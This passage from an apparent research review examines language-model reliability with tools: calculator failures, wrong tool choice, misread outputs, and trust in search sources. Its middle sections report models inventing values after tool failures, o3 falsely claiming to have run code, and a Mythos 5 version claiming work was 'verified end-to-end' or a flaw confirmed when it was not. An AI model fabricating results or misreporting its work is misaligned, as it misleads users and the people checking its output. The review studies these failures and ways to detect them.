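A broken calculator explains most of the 37.92-point loss more simply than harm from making calls does. The prompt told the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head, but the calculator returned nothing useful, so a model that obeyed could not finish the problem. The gain of 27.76 points mostly reflects fixing the calculator. It makes more sense to combine the two changes, which gives a net loss of 10.16 points from adding a working calculator.

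Even that figure reflects a difference in prompts as well as the effect of the tool. The plain prompt asked for step-by-step working before the answer, while the tool prompt asked for the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards. The model may have lost accuracy because it wrote out less of its reasoning. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that models that reasoned at length without tools beat models that used tools without such reasoning, and that models that did both performed best.

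Using the calculator lowered accuracy even without the distracting sentences. On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.20% by plain reasoning and 75.40% with the calculator, a wider gap than the average. The loss depended more on the task, since the same model lost only 0.62 points on HotpotQA, where the tools searched and read supplied passages.

GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and the arithmetic was easy enough that a calculator could help only a little. In Wu and colleagues' word problems, which had larger numbers, requiring a calculator hurt Mistral Small 3.1 but slightly helped GPT-5.5. Training can also make a calculator helpful where it was harmful. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), models practised Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, and a calculator improved their results both after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues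 have shown that a badly set up calculator can make a model fail problems it could already solve, but they have not isolated any harm from tool calls themselves.

### What reduces the errors

Half of GPT-4.1-mini's errors with the calculator came from too few successful calculations, so Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried to stop models from finishing too soon. They trained a small classifier to decide, whenever a model was about to answer, whether the harness should demand another call. On held-out problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%. When the model was also asked to reason in words before the next call, its accuracy rose to 74.88%, closing about three-quarters of the gap to its score without tools. For GPT-4.1-mini, the better of the two versions closed less than 5% of its own gap.

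Helpful error messages address a different set of mistakes, those that make a call invalid. In ToolScan, the harness checked each call before running it. If the model had invented a function, the reply listed the real ones, and if an argument had the wrong name or type, the reply explained what the tool required. Models completed more requests with these messages, and without them they often repeated the same mistake. But the harness sends no error message when a model requests workplace jokes instead of food jokes, because the call is valid.

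Developers can also make the choice easier by offering fewer, more distinct tools. When Qi and colleagues added two or three tools with names similar to the correct one, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrong choices rose from 22.7% to 38.0%, and Qwen-3.5-9B's rose from 19.4% to 36.0%. Removing near-duplicates should reverse much of that increase, at least for small models. Kokane and colleagues also found lower accuracy when function names were similar. Familiar names probably help too, since models do much worse with unfamiliar ones.

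A developer who can't choose the tool names may be able to change how the model processes them. Qi and colleagues built a program that detects from a model's hidden states when its expectations conflict with the actual tool list, and then increases the model's attention to the listed names and descriptions. Under the changed names, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong tool choices from 50.4% to 8.6%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it reduced errors in argument values by less than one percentage point on average across six models.

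When several tools could do a job, a developer can tell the model which to prefer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, gave every tool a penalty that was lower if the tool was dependable and easy to check. The penalty was 2 for a calculator, 3 for loading a database, 7 for predicting with logistic regression (a simple statistical method whose workings a person can inspect), 20 for BERT (an older neural network) and 30 for asking the language model itself. The prompt told the model to draft up to four solutions, add up the penalties for each and carry out the one with the lowest total, without giving up accuracy.

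The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 13 types of question about patents and research papers, for 65 combinations. The average cost was similar or lower in 61. Because the researchers measured reliability with the same costs they had put in the prompt, this shows that the models followed those costs, not that their answers became more reliable. Accuracy is the better test, and it was similar or higher in 48 combinations.

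Some scores changed far more than the averages, in both directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 40% to 100% on one type of question, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 52% to 5% on another. On questions of medium difficulty, all five models did slightly worse on average. With the ranking, the model still has to draft the solutions and add up their costs. Ordinary code could add up the costs and pick the draft with the lowest total, but it could not tell whether that draft would answer the question.

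### Measuring what a harness cannot catch

Most of these experiments don't distinguish errors that ordinary software can already block from errors it can't. A better test would run the strongest current models in a harness that enforces schemas and tool names and returns clear error messages, then count only the wrong calls that still get through. It would present each request with familiar and new tool names, with every detail supplied and with one missing, and with the right tool present and absent. In every condition, models would have the same room to reason and could ask a question or decline.

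This part of the critics' case would no longer apply to current models if the remaining errors were rare and stayed rare when the names changed. It would still apply if strong models kept sending plausible but wrong values, especially if they made the same mistake every time. Developers would then need to get those values from somewhere other than the model, such as the user or a stored record, or check them independently.

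## Whether models use and report results faithfully

A model that has made the right call still has to use what comes back. This step is *r* in the formula for a single tool call, and it can go wrong in four ways:

- The model misreads a correct result, for example by taking a figure from the wrong record.
- It overrides a correct result with something it remembers.
- It invents a result when the tool returned nothing usable.
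- It lets the result stand in for an argument that the task also required.

A model that misreads or overrides a correct result usually gives the user a wrong answer. If it invents a result, it also misleads the user about where the answer came from. A missing argument is easy to overlook because the answer may be right.

### Picking one value out of a long result

Many business tools return long lists of nested records. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models real results from services for hotels, car hire, flight seats, shoes and company filings. The results averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service. The models had to answer 1,298 questions by looking up one value, listing the records that met a condition, or combining several records, for example by adding up their values.

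GPT-4o's accuracy was 77% at best. One common error was taking the right kind of value from the wrong record. For example, a model asked for the area of one type of hotel room gave the area of another. Some hotel records also had three fields with almost the same meaning: "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy".

When the researchers lengthened the tool results from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. When they cut each result down to the parts needed to answer the question, about a twelfth of the original, accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points. A developer could not use this method, because it relied on the code behind the correct answer to decide what to keep, but it shows how much the irrelevant material reduced accuracy.

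All of these models are now old, and misreading may not be the main problem even for weak ones. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four main kinds of failure among small open models handling simulated customer-service requests, but breaking the company's rules and misunderstanding the conversation were more common.

### Letting code read the result first

A model can avoid reading a long result by writing a short program that extracts the answer. Kate and colleagues compared reading with writing code on the same questions. The table shows how often switching from reading to code changed whether GPT-4o was right.

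| Kind of question | Wrong by reading, right with code | Right by reading, wrong with code |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 1% | 14% |
| List matching records | 26% | 8% |
| Combine records | 40% | 2% |

Writing code to process a tool's result helped when the model had to go through many records but hurt when it had to find only one. Ten of the 15 models did better on simple lookups when they read the result themselves instead of writing code. GPT-4o's programs almost always ran without an error, so its remaining mistakes came mostly from programs that extracted the wrong information.

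The advantage of code also depended on the test conditions. When the models reasoned in writing first, and the marking allowed extra words around the answer, 10 of the 15 did better by reading than by using code, even on questions that combined records. Today's leading models usually reason before they answer, so these results are weak evidence of how much code would help them.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that goes further, because the model's code calls the tools itself and the raw results never enter the prompt. In its example, a manager asks which members of a 20-person team went over their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, Claude would have to read more than 2,000 expense lines and add them up. Instead it writes a script, shown here in shortened form:

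```python
for person in team:
    expenses = get_expenses(person.id, "Q3")
    total = sum(item.amount for item in expenses)
    if total > travel_limit[person.level]:
        print(person.name, total)
```

Claude then reads only the two or three names that the script prints. In Anthropic's tests, the feature cut average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. With gains this modest, misread results can't have caused most of the errors on those tasks, unless the code introduced nearly as many errors as it removed.

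The script can also miss errors that a careful reader might notice. If the records included office supplies, it would count them as travel. If a lookup failed and returned an empty list, the total would be 0, as if the person had spent nothing. A developer can prevent the second error by making the tool raise an error when it has no data, which stops the script.

### Overriding a correct result

GPT-3 sometimes ignored a calculator result that conflicted with its own answer, but nearly all the newer models in Soni's tests skipped the tool more often than they ignored its results. Overriding a tool is sometimes desirable, as when Meijer's model rejected a calculator's wrong sum.

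*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) gives evidence that a model can readily give up a claim it has made. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, had to decide whether any record satisfied a rule requiring three fields to be "yes". In one case it named Lucas without checking one field in Emma's record. The researchers returned to the same point in the conversation and supplied the missing result. The model withdrew its claim about Lucas when the result meant "yes" for Emma, presumably because two records now fitted the rule, and kept the claim when the result meant "no".

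The model corrected every claim that the researchers selected for this test when the tool returned evidence against it, but corrected none when the tool's reply contained no value. It kept stating that Lucas was the answer, although it still had no information about Emma. This was one small set-up, but the model's problem there was clearly what it did without evidence, since it made good use of the evidence it got.

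### Inventing a result when none came

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models tell the user when a well-formed tool call returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 requests for values held in fictional internal systems, such as a stock level or a patient's blood test. The test harness forced the model to call the tool and returned the same unusable result on every attempt. The model could not know the value from memory, so the right response was always to report that the lookup had failed.

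One request asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The tool returns the status "ok" and the value "#Zx!!". The researchers give examples of four kinds of reply:

| Kind of reply | What the model tells the user | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned something unreadable, so it can't give the balance | No |
| False excuse | It has no access to account balances | Yes |
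| Hedged value | The balance seems to be #Zx!!, which may be corrupted | No |
| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30" | Yes |

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. A larger Google model sorted the replies. The main results cover 688 of the requests. They leave out the other 336 because the user wanted something outside the tool's stated purpose, so blaming the tool's limits could have been accurate.

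Of the 688 replies, 14.10% were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on whether the tool reported its own failure.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| A result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A result without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired information | OK | 18.6% |
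| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

The average for the six unsignalled failures is 18.8%. The overall figure of 14.10% is lower because a quarter of the requests had signalled failures. The overall figure would be different in a real company, where some failures are much more common than others.

The researchers count a reply as fabrication even if the model only repeats the unusable value. A customer who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" can see that something is wrong, so such a reply is far less dangerous than an invented balance, or last month's balance presented as today's. The two highest rates are for failures that left the model something to repeat, so repetition may account for many of those replies.

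### One line that nearly removed the problem

Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. The model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Dishonest replies fell from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). The instruction improved 92 replies and made one worse.

Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a set way to report failure, worked less well. With two versions of that instruction, 4.51% and 6.54% of replies were still dishonest. The researchers conclude that the main thing the model lacked was an approved alternative to answering. They also examined prompts from nine developer frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool failed. Training can have a similar effect if the reward depends only on the final answer, because the model gets no credit for admitting failure.

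This explanation is plausible, but the instruction that worked best also told the model to write FAILED for errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. These are most of the faults in the test, so some of the improvement may have come from listing them.

The instruction helped less with other prompts. With the prompt from CrewAI, a framework for building such systems, it reduced dishonest replies from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the subject areas reserved for the final test. With the prompts from two other frameworks, LlamaIndex and smolagents, the rates fell to 3.56% and 5.81%, respectively.

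The study also can't show how often the line would make a model reject a good result, because every result in it was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. A developer would need to know the false-alarm rate before relying on the line.

Both sides can cite these results. Critics can point out that it takes no special skill to recognize that "[REDACTED]" is not a bank balance, yet the model replied dishonestly in nearly half of those cases. The tool had returned the wrong status, but the unusable value was in the model's context. Supporters of tools and training can reply that the same model was honest more than 99% of the time once the prompt gave it a way to report failure. That would suggest the model already had the necessary ability, and a better prompt or better training could get it to use that ability.

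The results also fit the case for outside checks. A harness can read the status line and withhold any answer marked FAILED. It should also reject replies that omit the line, since 45.8% to 49.1% of those were fabrications. But the model writes the line, so this isn't an independent check. Ordinary code could also turn empty or redacted results into reported errors before the model sees them. The researchers suggest this but did not test it, and it would not catch a false value that looks normal.

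Three other models were also tested with some of the prompts. Telling these models to rely on the tool's value raised their fabrication rates by 6 to 17 points, and telling them to verify the result lowered the rates. None of the three was nearly as capable as the strongest models of December 2026.

### Claiming to have used a tool

A model can also report a tool result without having called the tool. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. It sometimes claimed to have used its own laptop. In OpenAI's tests, o3 tended to make more claims than its predecessor o1, and so made more true claims and more false ones.

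OpenAI has since started looking for such behaviour before it releases a model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the new model wrote the last reply in conversations typical of recent use, and software labelled the replies for several kinds of deception. One category is "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour OpenAI had already found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

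Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, summarised in *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), provides better evidence about a strong recent model. Anthropic examined 886 sessions in which a nearly final version of the model did everyday work inside the company. It found 41 cases in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, 16 in which it falsely claimed to have finished or verified work, and 3 in which it invented details. If each of the 16 false claims came from a different session, they affected 1.8% of sessions. Claude did the initial screening and may have missed some cases.

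In one of the sessions, Mythos 5 changed a program for reporting revenue. The model ran four real checks on the program's structure but never ran the program itself, then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the program and got an error. In another session, the model opened a test session to investigate a possible security flaw, did nothing in it, and reported the flaw as real.

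Users have also complained that Claude Opus 4.8 invented output for cancelled tool calls (*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, 2026), but complaints can't show how often this happens.

False claims of this kind are easier to catch than most model errors because the harness runs every call and can keep a record. Ordinary code can compare a claim such as "I ran the tests" with that record, and could have found that the security test session was empty. The claim about the revenue program is harder to check because a developer would first have to specify which calls count as verifying the program end to end.

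### When a result replaces the argument

A model can call a tool correctly and report the result honestly, but still give the user too little reason to believe its conclusion. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues studied this by having seven models from 2025 attempt 1,000 competition-level mathematics problems with and without a Python interpreter. Code is useful for these problems but not enough to solve them.

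The researchers compared the reasoning only where the final answer was correct. GPT-5 read the two solutions in random order and scored each for faulty logic, unproven assumptions, poor choice of method and algebra mistakes. It chose the solution with the lower error score. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Preferred reasoning without code | Preferred reasoning with code |
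|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% | 47.6% |

Accuracy rose most for o4-mini, by 19.3 points with the interpreter, and GPT-5 slightly preferred the reasoning that o4-mini wrote with code. GPT-5's preference for reasoning written without code was strongest for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly with the interpreter. GPT-5 preferred the reasoning written without code for five of the seven models in the study, but the two exceptions were the models whose accuracy improved most. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally gain accuracy at the expense of their reasoning.

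A second measure was the share of steps in a reference solution that were missing from the model's own. This share was slightly higher with code for all seven models, rising from 46.2% to 48.8% on average. However, a solution that takes a different valid route will also lack some of those steps. The researchers read 70 of the most suspicious solutions and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them.

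In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. A script tried every possible pairing for each starting number up to a limit and found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are the only solutions, but the search could not prove it because it did not check starting numbers above the limit.

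The missing argument is short. If the smallest number is n, the two products on one side add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), or 2n² + 6n + 2. The product on the other side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if

n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0

The left side equals (n − 6)(n + 3), so n can be at most 6. The script had already checked those six cases, so its results and this argument together form a complete proof.

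For someone who needs only the answer, the missing argument matters less than the rise in average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. But relying on a search without an argument will sometimes produce a wrong answer. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a search that stopped there would suggest that it is always prime, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The argument also matters to a student who wants to understand the solution, or to anyone who has to check it without repeating the search.

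The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. When they told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training GPT-4.1 on pairs of better and worse solutions raised the preference rate to 58.2%, with accuracy at 27.6%. The accuracy gain after training is too small to mean much, but the result suggests that a model can explain its answers better without becoming less accurate.

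### Comparing reports with the record

A decisive test would give the strongest current models a realistic mixture of good tool results, failures that are signalled and failures that are not. It would run each request with and without a status line, and with and without a harness that turns obviously unusable results into errors. People would grade a large sample of the replies, distinguishing invented values from repeated placeholders and counting the good results that models wrongly rejected. Software would check every claim about a tool against the record of calls.

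If strong models still invented results when they had a clear way to report failure, the critics would be right that a model's account of its own work needs independent checking. If fabrication almost disappeared without many false alarms, most of the problem would lie in how developers set up the tools and prompts. The mathematics problems need a separate test, with questions for which a quick search suggests the wrong answer. A model that treated its search as proof would get them wrong, so the test would show how often a missing argument leads to a wrong answer.

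## What changes when the tool itself can be wrong

A working calculator returns the right answer to any expression it receives, so if the system's final answer is wrong, the model made the mistake. A search engine can receive a perfect query, work as intended, and still return a page that is false, out of date or irrelevant. It looks for pages that match the query, and a false page can match as well as a true one.

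Outdated pages are especially hard to spot. The reported death toll of the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar kept rising, so an article that was accurate when published could be wrong a week later. Web pages can also contain text written to mislead the model itself.

A model can usually just copy a calculator's result, but it has to judge what a search engine returns, because the search engine can't be assumed to be reliable.

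### When to believe the source

A model should follow a source over its own memory when the source is more likely to be right. Accepting everything it retrieves would make it repeat the errors in its sources, but always relying on memory would make it reject true corrections, including those it searched for.

Let q be the probability that the source is right and k the probability that memory is right, and suppose the two are independent. The choice between them matters only when one is right and the other wrong. The source alone is right with probability q(1 − k), or q − qk, and memory alone with probability k(1 − q), or k − qk. Following the source is therefore more likely to give the right answer whenever q is larger than k.

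Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, and its memory is right on 70% of them and its source on 90%. Both are right on 630 questions, only the source on 270, only memory on 70, and neither on 30. If the model always follows the source, it gets 900 right, but it had the right answer in memory for 70 of the 100 it got wrong.

To do better, the model has to recognize which questions it is likely to get right from memory. Suppose its memory is right 98% of the time on half the questions and 42% of the time on the other half, which still averages 70%. Under the rule, it should keep its own answer on the half it knows well and follow the source on the rest.

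| How the model chooses | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always trusts its memory | 700 |
| Always follows the source | 900 |
| Follows whichever is more likely to be right | 940 |
| Always picks the right answer if either has it | 970 |

In the third row the system is more reliable than its tool. The formula for a single tool call left no room for this, because it treated every wrong result as a wrong answer. For a search engine, t·r should become

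t·r + (1 − t)·d

where d is the chance that the model answers correctly even though the result was wrong. For a model that copies whatever it reads, d is zero.

The gain from 900 to 940 depends on the model identifying which questions it can answer reliably from memory. The gain also shrinks if the model's memory and the source share errors. If a model learned a popular myth in training and then finds the same myth online, the two agree, so there is no discrepancy to reveal the error.

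### Documents with altered facts

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both kinds of mistake in six models of that time. The researchers had GPT-4o write more than 1,200 questions from real pages about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and the years, names and places in Wikipedia articles. Each model answered from memory, then again with a passage in the prompt. Some passages were genuine. In others, the researchers had altered the answer by multiplying numbers by anything from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, or changing names slightly or absurdly.

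One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but changed its answer to 30 mg when shown the genuine passage. It kept to 20 mg when the passage was altered to give an absurd figure (3, 12 or 300 mg). When the altered figure was a plausible 45 mg, GPT-4o accepted it and gave an answer above the maximum dose.

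The table covers only the cases in which either memory or the passage was right, but not both.

| Model | Repeated a false passage when its memory was right | Accepted a true passage when its memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

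Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but Claude Opus repeated only about half as many false ones. A model can therefore become more sceptical of false pages without rejecting more true ones. Both models were still much worse judges than the checker in the earlier example. By Aksu's odds formula, the checker multiplied the odds of being right by 950, while a model's decision to follow a passage multiplied the odds that the passage was right by only about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2.9 for Claude Opus.

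Search can still improve GPT-4o's accuracy despite its figure of 60.8%. GPT-4o got 46.7% of the questions right from memory and 94.1% with the genuine passage. With a false passage it would get about 15% right, since it would have to recall the correct answer and keep it despite the passage. On those figures, passages help GPT-4o as long as more than about 40% of them are correct. If 95% were correct, it would answer about 90% of the questions correctly, nearly twice its score from memory. Wu, Wu and Zou point out that their test contains far more false passages than a model would normally receive.

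The averages also hide large differences between subjects. From memory, GPT-4o correctly answered 62.8% of the questions about Olympic records but only 8.8% of those about recent news. It had almost no knowledge to check a news article against, so following the source was the right policy, even though it left the model with no defence against false ones.

The models followed the rule to some extent. They were less likely to adopt a passage's figure if it was far from their initial answer, or if they had given that answer a high probability. But when the probability of the initial answer rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of following the passage fell by only 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

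The researchers then applied the rule in software. For each question, they ranked the model's confidence in each of its two answers against its usual confidence for answers of that kind, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Swapping in remembered answers at random, while rejecting a similar share of corrections, gave only 57.5%, so the model's confidence did help identify the right answer. However, the share of cases in which GPT-4o wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The rule therefore helps in a test full of false passages, but may do more harm than good where nearly every page is right.

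Adding four related passages made the models repeat false information less often, but it also made them use true information less. Claude Opus's accuracy with a genuine passage fell from 93.9% to 84.3%, and GPT-4o's from 94.1% to 92.2%.

### A calculator that lies

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models respond to a calculator that gives wrong answers. The researchers wrote 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), using numbers up to 1,000. They gave each model the problem along with a calculator's answer in which they had changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the same model achieved without a calculator. Models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it.

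A one-line warning that the tool can sometimes be wrong, with a request to verify the output, helped a great deal. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned step by step and the calculator was always wrong.

| Model | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

The two strongest models hardly needed the warning, because they checked the sum themselves. This is encouraging for supporters of better training, but the result comes from a task the models could already do. All the models became much worse at spotting errors when the correct answer was over a million, which is when a person would most want a calculator.

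In another test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and half the outputs were correct. GPT-4 was right between 91% and 97% of the time, depending on the prompt. The larger models caught most errors even on sums they could not solve, which is some evidence against the objection that judging a result takes the same competence as producing it. When warned, the smaller models tended to reject correct answers too.

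Errors that arose naturally were harder to spot than planted ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 checked the output of two programs that steer a simulated household robot, one that recognises objects and one that plans movements. On a scale where 100 means catching every error with no false alarms, neither model scored above 69.

### What newer models do

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones were already better at judging tool results. Soni's 2026 benchmark is more recent, but it doesn't distinguish good judgement from blind trust, because its tool was always right. Most of the models it tested rarely ignored a result that contradicted their memory, but a model that accepted every result would have made no mistakes once it had called the tool.

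Search can still make a recent model less accurate. GPT-5.5, for example, was less accurate on short factual questions when it was required to search. This result does not show whether the pages were wrong or the model misused good ones, and most studies of search products have the same ambiguity.

### Legal research with real cases

An early study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), tested legal research assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These assistants search databases of genuine legal documents, so outright false sources should be rare, yet they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it.

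A reliable archive did not make these assistants reliable, although even a genuine case can be the wrong source, for instance because a later court overruled it. The assistants did better than GPT-4 did without a legal database. The study has no figure for lawyers doing the same research, so it can't show whether the assistants were worse than the people who might use them.

### How assistants handle the news

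The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to produce *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest tests of answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and were not chosen to trick the assistants. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

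That 45% combines several faults, though press reports often presented it as the share of false answers. Only 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy. The most common fault, in 31% of answers, was sourcing, which includes claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source at all. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three. The four had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

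The EBU report gives examples of bad sources and of good sources badly used, but no count that separates them.

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Outdated source | Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 |
| Unsuitable source | Gemini used a satirical radio segment to answer whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute |
| Source misread | ChatGPT wrote that police reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration; the BBC article put the new investigation during his appeal |
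| Source misquoted | Perplexity changed the words of a union leader that the BBC had quoted correctly |
| Silence taken as evidence | Perplexity found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not given one |

Even the first two rows are partly the model's fault. The 2006 article was presumably true when it appeared, and the satire was never meant as news. A careful reader would have checked the date or noticed the jokes. Copilot also failed to draw a conclusion from a fact in its own answer when it told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025.

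Of the answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. Ordinary software could check that each quotation appears on the cited page and that each link works. This would catch invented quotes and dead links, but an accurate quotation from a page that contains false information would still pass.

The study has two weaknesses. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the researchers suspect this encouraged Gemini to credit broadcasters with things they had not reported. The graders also worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were asked to use, and the EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The graders knew that the answers came from AI assistants, though not which assistant had written each one.

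Journalists found at least a minor issue in 81% of the AI answers, but no one graded human answers on the same form, so it is hard to know whether a colleague's quick summary would have done much better.

The results are also old. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the questions and product versions changed between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

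### Tests from 2026

For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, a total of 2,100 factual questions for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. The questions came from that day's BBC News reports in six regional services, so the models could not have learned the answers in training and had to find them. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), accuracy differed substantially between regions and fell sharply when the prompts were imperfect. The search engines may have found worse pages in some languages, or the models may have read those languages less well.

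False claims that governments spread on purpose are a harder test of judgement, because many pages may repeat them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots caught the false premise.

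Across the experiment, the chatbots mostly pushed back against the false stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots but still pushed back more than half the time. This reassuring result is more believable because NewsGuard has a commercial interest in worries about false news. The comparison with search engines is useful because many people would otherwise look there, but it does not show what people would have believed after reading the search results.

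Good results on 30 questions don't mean that chatbots avoid bad sources in general. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported that chatbots do cite them. But a count of bad citations overstates the number of false answers, because a chatbot can cite a propaganda site for a harmless fact or to contradict the site's claims.

Ordinary changes in rules and prices may cause more errors than propaganda does. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they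 applied everywhere. The reader can't tell whether an outdated answer came from an old web page or from the model's training data.

Which?, a British consumer group, tested chatbots on money questions and found that their accuracy ranged from 58% to 67%. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist and directed people with lost pensions to an advice service that had closed. Better sources might have prevented the second error, but the first is a different problem because the model invented the product rather than repeating outdated information.

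### Giving people the same pages

None of this evidence shows how often people make errors when doing the same job. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an error rate of 20% would be alarming or good news, because ordinary readers with a search engine might make errors 5% of the time or 40% of the time.

Researchers could give current models and a group of volunteers the same questions and retrieved pages. Some sets of pages would include a true page that corrects a common misconception, some a plausible but false page, some an outdated page, and some pages from several sites that had copied the same mistake. In at least one part of the test, false pages would need to be no more common than in real searches, so that rejecting every page would not improve a model's score. Each model would also answer from memory, so that researchers could see what it would have answered without the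 pages.

For every wrong answer, graders would record whether the retrieved pages contained the right one. If they usually did, the models misused good sources, and better training or a check on quotations and dates should help. If they usually didn't, the fix is to improve the search engine or change which sites it may search, and a more capable model would help less.

The critics would be right about search if strong models kept repeating plausible falsehoods that the volunteers rejected. If the models rejected as many falsehoods as careful people did, and still accepted the true corrections, an unreliable tool would be no more of an obstacle for them than for anyone else who looks something up.

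## Whether errors build up or get corrected over long tasks

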